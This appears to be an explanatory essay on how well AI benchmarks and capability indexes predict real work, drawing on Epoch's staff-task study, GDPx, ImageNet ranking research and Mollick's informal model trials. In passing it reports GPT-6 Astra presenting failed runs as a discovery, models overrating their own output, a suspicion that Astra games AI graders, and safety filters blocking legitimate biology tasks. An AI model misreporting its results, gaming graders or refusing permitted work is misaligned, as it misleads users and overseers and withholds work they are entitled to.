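Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than skill at its own benchmarks. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The capability estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of these time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. But this is agreement between two kinds of test, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have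 no good y-axis* points out that both could share the same distortions. Checking the index against expert judgement requires people who can recognise good work.

### Epoch's work-task study

Epoch ran such a check by testing whether AI could do its staff's work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to have AI do his job in February 2026. The AI failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment.

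Six leading models each attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart report that the models received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, using rubrics based on what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

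In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. When Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index.

| Round | Astra on work tasks | Fable on work tasks | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 65% | 65% | Astra 169, Fable 166 |
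| November | 65% | 82% | Roughly tied |

So only the index separated the two models in October, and only the graders did in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch would accept from a contractor.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow but included so much information that the chart was hard to read, whereas an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

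The November models had similar trouble with research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason to pay for human graders.

A 17-point gap between two models is weaker evidence when it comes from only 11 tasks, and how weak depends on how much the difference between the models varies from task to task. If that difference has a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 17. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is about 9, and the gap is only borderline evidence. The two rounds are also poor evidence of a trend unless Epoch's tasks and graders stayed the same.

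The results don't show that the index is useless either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index in October. In the work study, GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place with Fable 5.1, which was only three points lower on the index. Mantell and Stewart report that models with downloadable weights struggled even on well-defined tasks. Range restriction can make a hiring test look weak among people already hired, and it may also make the index look weak among the leading models.

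### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. The items a model satisfies may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but were much worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run. If a rubric gives one point for each, a model that only suggests directions gets half marks for less than half of the work.

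Employers also often need every important item to be right. If a report has ten essential requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 82% this rises to about 14%, and at 93% to about 48%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a model can improve for years without producing a report that anyone could publish unchanged, then become useful quite suddenly.

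An unfinished draft can still save time. If a researcher would need ten hours to write a report, but only two to check the model's version and five to fix it, the draft saves three hours. If the faults are hard to find, checking might take four hours and repairs seven, so using the draft would take an hour longer than writing the report from scratch. The rubric score is the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues think the need for checking may help explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

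A score is much more useful to an employer once the model passes the task reliably. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that AI can do leaves only tasks it can't do yet, which affects how to read the statement that no model met the standard on any task. Putting one passed task back would barely change the average (a model with 65% on eleven tasks and 100% on a twelfth would average 68%), but the headline would then be that AI could do one task in twelve.

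The standard also comes from a single organisation, Epoch, which employs researchers who write about AI and designers who like clean charts. A trade magazine might have preferred Fable's crowded chart. The graders were deciding whether an AI model had met the standard of their own profession, which may have made some of them strict. Their verdict is good evidence of how well the models do Epoch's work, but weaker evidence of how well they would draft letters for an insurer.

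### What easily marked tasks leave out

Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed mark a response by comparing it with a stored answer. This is cheap, and two people who run the same test get the same result. But it favours work with one right answer, and developers can use the same kind of automatic check in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a model's successful attempts. Models may therefore improve fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks measure best. Epoch's results fit this account, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed broader judgement.

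In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This is evidence that rising benchmark scores reflect more than better performance on tests. But it is compatible with Epoch's results, because a model can get better at research design every few months and still fall short of a good researcher.

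Benchmark builders also shape the ranking when they choose which kinds of work to include. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, launched a benchmark called GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say in *GDPx* that they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where the most capable models are worth their price, and think choosing domains by their share of the economy would be a mistake.

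That is a reasonable choice for tracking the most advanced models, but an insurer can't assume that the ranking applies to its own letters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, the two leading models, which Epoch ranked in the opposite order.

One domain may explain much of that lead. In the alignment domain, which tests whether a model behaves as it should, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of Astra's gain came from asking permission before acting and keeping personal data private in healthcare and insurance tasks. If all 11 domains counted equally, alignment would account for 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point lead.

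Kan and colleagues published a second leaderboard that leaves out alignment, biology and cybersecurity, where safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task, and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI still led. Kan and colleagues think either version could be called correct. A biologist whose requests the filters block has good reason to count refusals as failures, but someone who wants to know what the model could do without the filters can reasonably ignore them.

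### Training towards the test

A developer has at least two ways to raise a benchmark score without improving the model's work. The simpler is contamination, in which the questions and answers get into the training data. Researchers can look for it by writing new versions of the questions. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a problem, or changing the names in an arithmetic question, drastically changed performance.

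Epoch ran a similar check with a video game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The game is nearly a decade old, and models have been trained on a lot of writing about it, so Epoch also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, which suggests that memory of the old game wasn't the only reason for the original results. The higher figure doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's.

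The other way is to practise the type of question without seeing the actual ones. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches its pupils to pass the SAT, the American university entrance test. New questions in the same style won't reveal this practice, because the model really has become better at them. Only a different kind of task will show how far the improvement extends.

Mowshowitz suspects something like this with GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, and he says user feedback is mostly negative. If he is right, Astra should do better against other models when software grades the work than when people do. The results on Epoch's hand-graded tasks fit that prediction. A simpler explanation is that Fable suits Epoch's kind of work, and one comparison can't distinguish between the two.

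### The case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts that benchmark scores depend on the details of a test. But a firm choosing between models needs only their ranking, and Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings can carry over to new conditions even when scores do not.

Benjamin Recht's best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), he and three colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, so the original scores were a poor forecast of it. But the models that did best on the old photographs generally still did best on the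 new ones.

Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt went further with *ImageNot* (2024), a collection of images that they designed to be unlike ImageNet. They trained the best-known model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Epoch's formula predicts this pattern. A harder test lowers every model's score, but the order changes only if the test is harder for some models than for others.

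Language models are a harder case, because each developer trains on different data. Hardt and two colleagues examined 61 of them on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). The models' rankings on different benchmarks often conflicted, even when the benchmarks were meant to test similar skills. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing them on it. This made the rankings agree much more closely, and a single number per model accounted for most of the differences in scores.

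Hardt and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. Giving every model the same preparation before the test measures more fairly what each could learn to do. But a firm that buys access to a finished model gets it with whatever preparation its developer gave it. If Fable has had more practice at writing research reports than Astra, that is an advantage for someone who wants a research report. The argument is therefore stronger for a firm that plans to train an open model on its own letters than for one that will use a commercial model as it comes.

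### Interviewing a model for the job

In *Giving Your AI a Job Interview* (2025), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, advises organisations to test models several times on realistic tasks from their own work, and to have experts compare the results without knowing which model produced them. He asked several models to rate a plan to deliver guacamole by drone. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models rated the plan much more favourably than others. An exam score wouldn't reveal this difference, which would matter to a company that asks a model for advice on thousands of decisions.

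*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) shows the advantages of having a judge who knows the subject. Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and planned a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects were coming up. Mollick marks business plans for a living, and would have been impressed if a team of his students had written this one. He did not launch it, so nobody knows whether it would have made money.

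He also asked for an enjoyable online version of a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish. When he asked about particular poems, the model gave confident readings that took no account of what Auden had written about them. It could fix each fault in minutes, but only after he pointed it out. An automatic check for factual errors would have passed the dull version, and Epoch's graders found the same pattern.

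These trials have the weaknesses of an informal job interview. Mollick knew which model he was testing, chose the tasks, and judged the results alone. He wondered whether the problems with the Auden course were a fault in the AI, a difference in taste, or his failure to say what he wanted. The blind comparisons he recommends to organisations would address some of these weaknesses, much as structured interviews improve on unstructured ones.

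Kan and colleagues also object that most people who praise or criticise models online aren't working on problems hard enough to test them, so their impressions reflect how pleasant a model is to use. That may be true, but it matters only to buyers with hard problems. If two models can both do everything a firm needs, the more pleasant one is the better choice.

### What would decide between them

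Hardt and Mollick could both be right about different purchases, so it is useful to compare two predictions. If rankings carry over, the leading model on general benchmarks should usually be the best in most firms. If each job needs its own interview, the best model should vary from firm to firm, and a firm's own test should predict it better than a public ranking.

Researchers could test this by recruiting, say, 40 firms that do different kinds of work. Each firm would run its own blind test of the same six models, then use all six for several months, assigning each piece of work to a model at random. The researchers would record something that neither ranking had used, such as the share of replies that staff sent without changes, or how long staff spent correcting them. They could then see which ranking better predicted the results in each firm. They would need a separate measure because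 reusing the firm's original test would bias the comparison towards Mollick's view, and using another benchmark would bias it towards Hardt's.

The size of each firm's test would affect the outcome. Suppose staff would accept 85% of one model's replies and 80% of another's. If they judge 50 replies from each, to different letters, the worse model will score higher about one time in four. With 1,000 replies each, that would almost never happen. A public benchmark with thousands of questions can therefore identify the better model more reliably than a small private test, even if its questions are less relevant. A firm can reduce the noise by giving both models the same letters.

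The study would also need models of very different quality as well as several close rivals. Public rankings would probably separate a leading model from one that is two years old, but that would be little evidence that they can separate Astra from Fable. If the rankings still predicted the winner among close rivals in most of the 40 firms, a firm could skip the interview. If different firms found different winners, and each firm found the same winner again when it repeated its tests on new work, no general ranking could replace the interview, however many benchmarks it combined.
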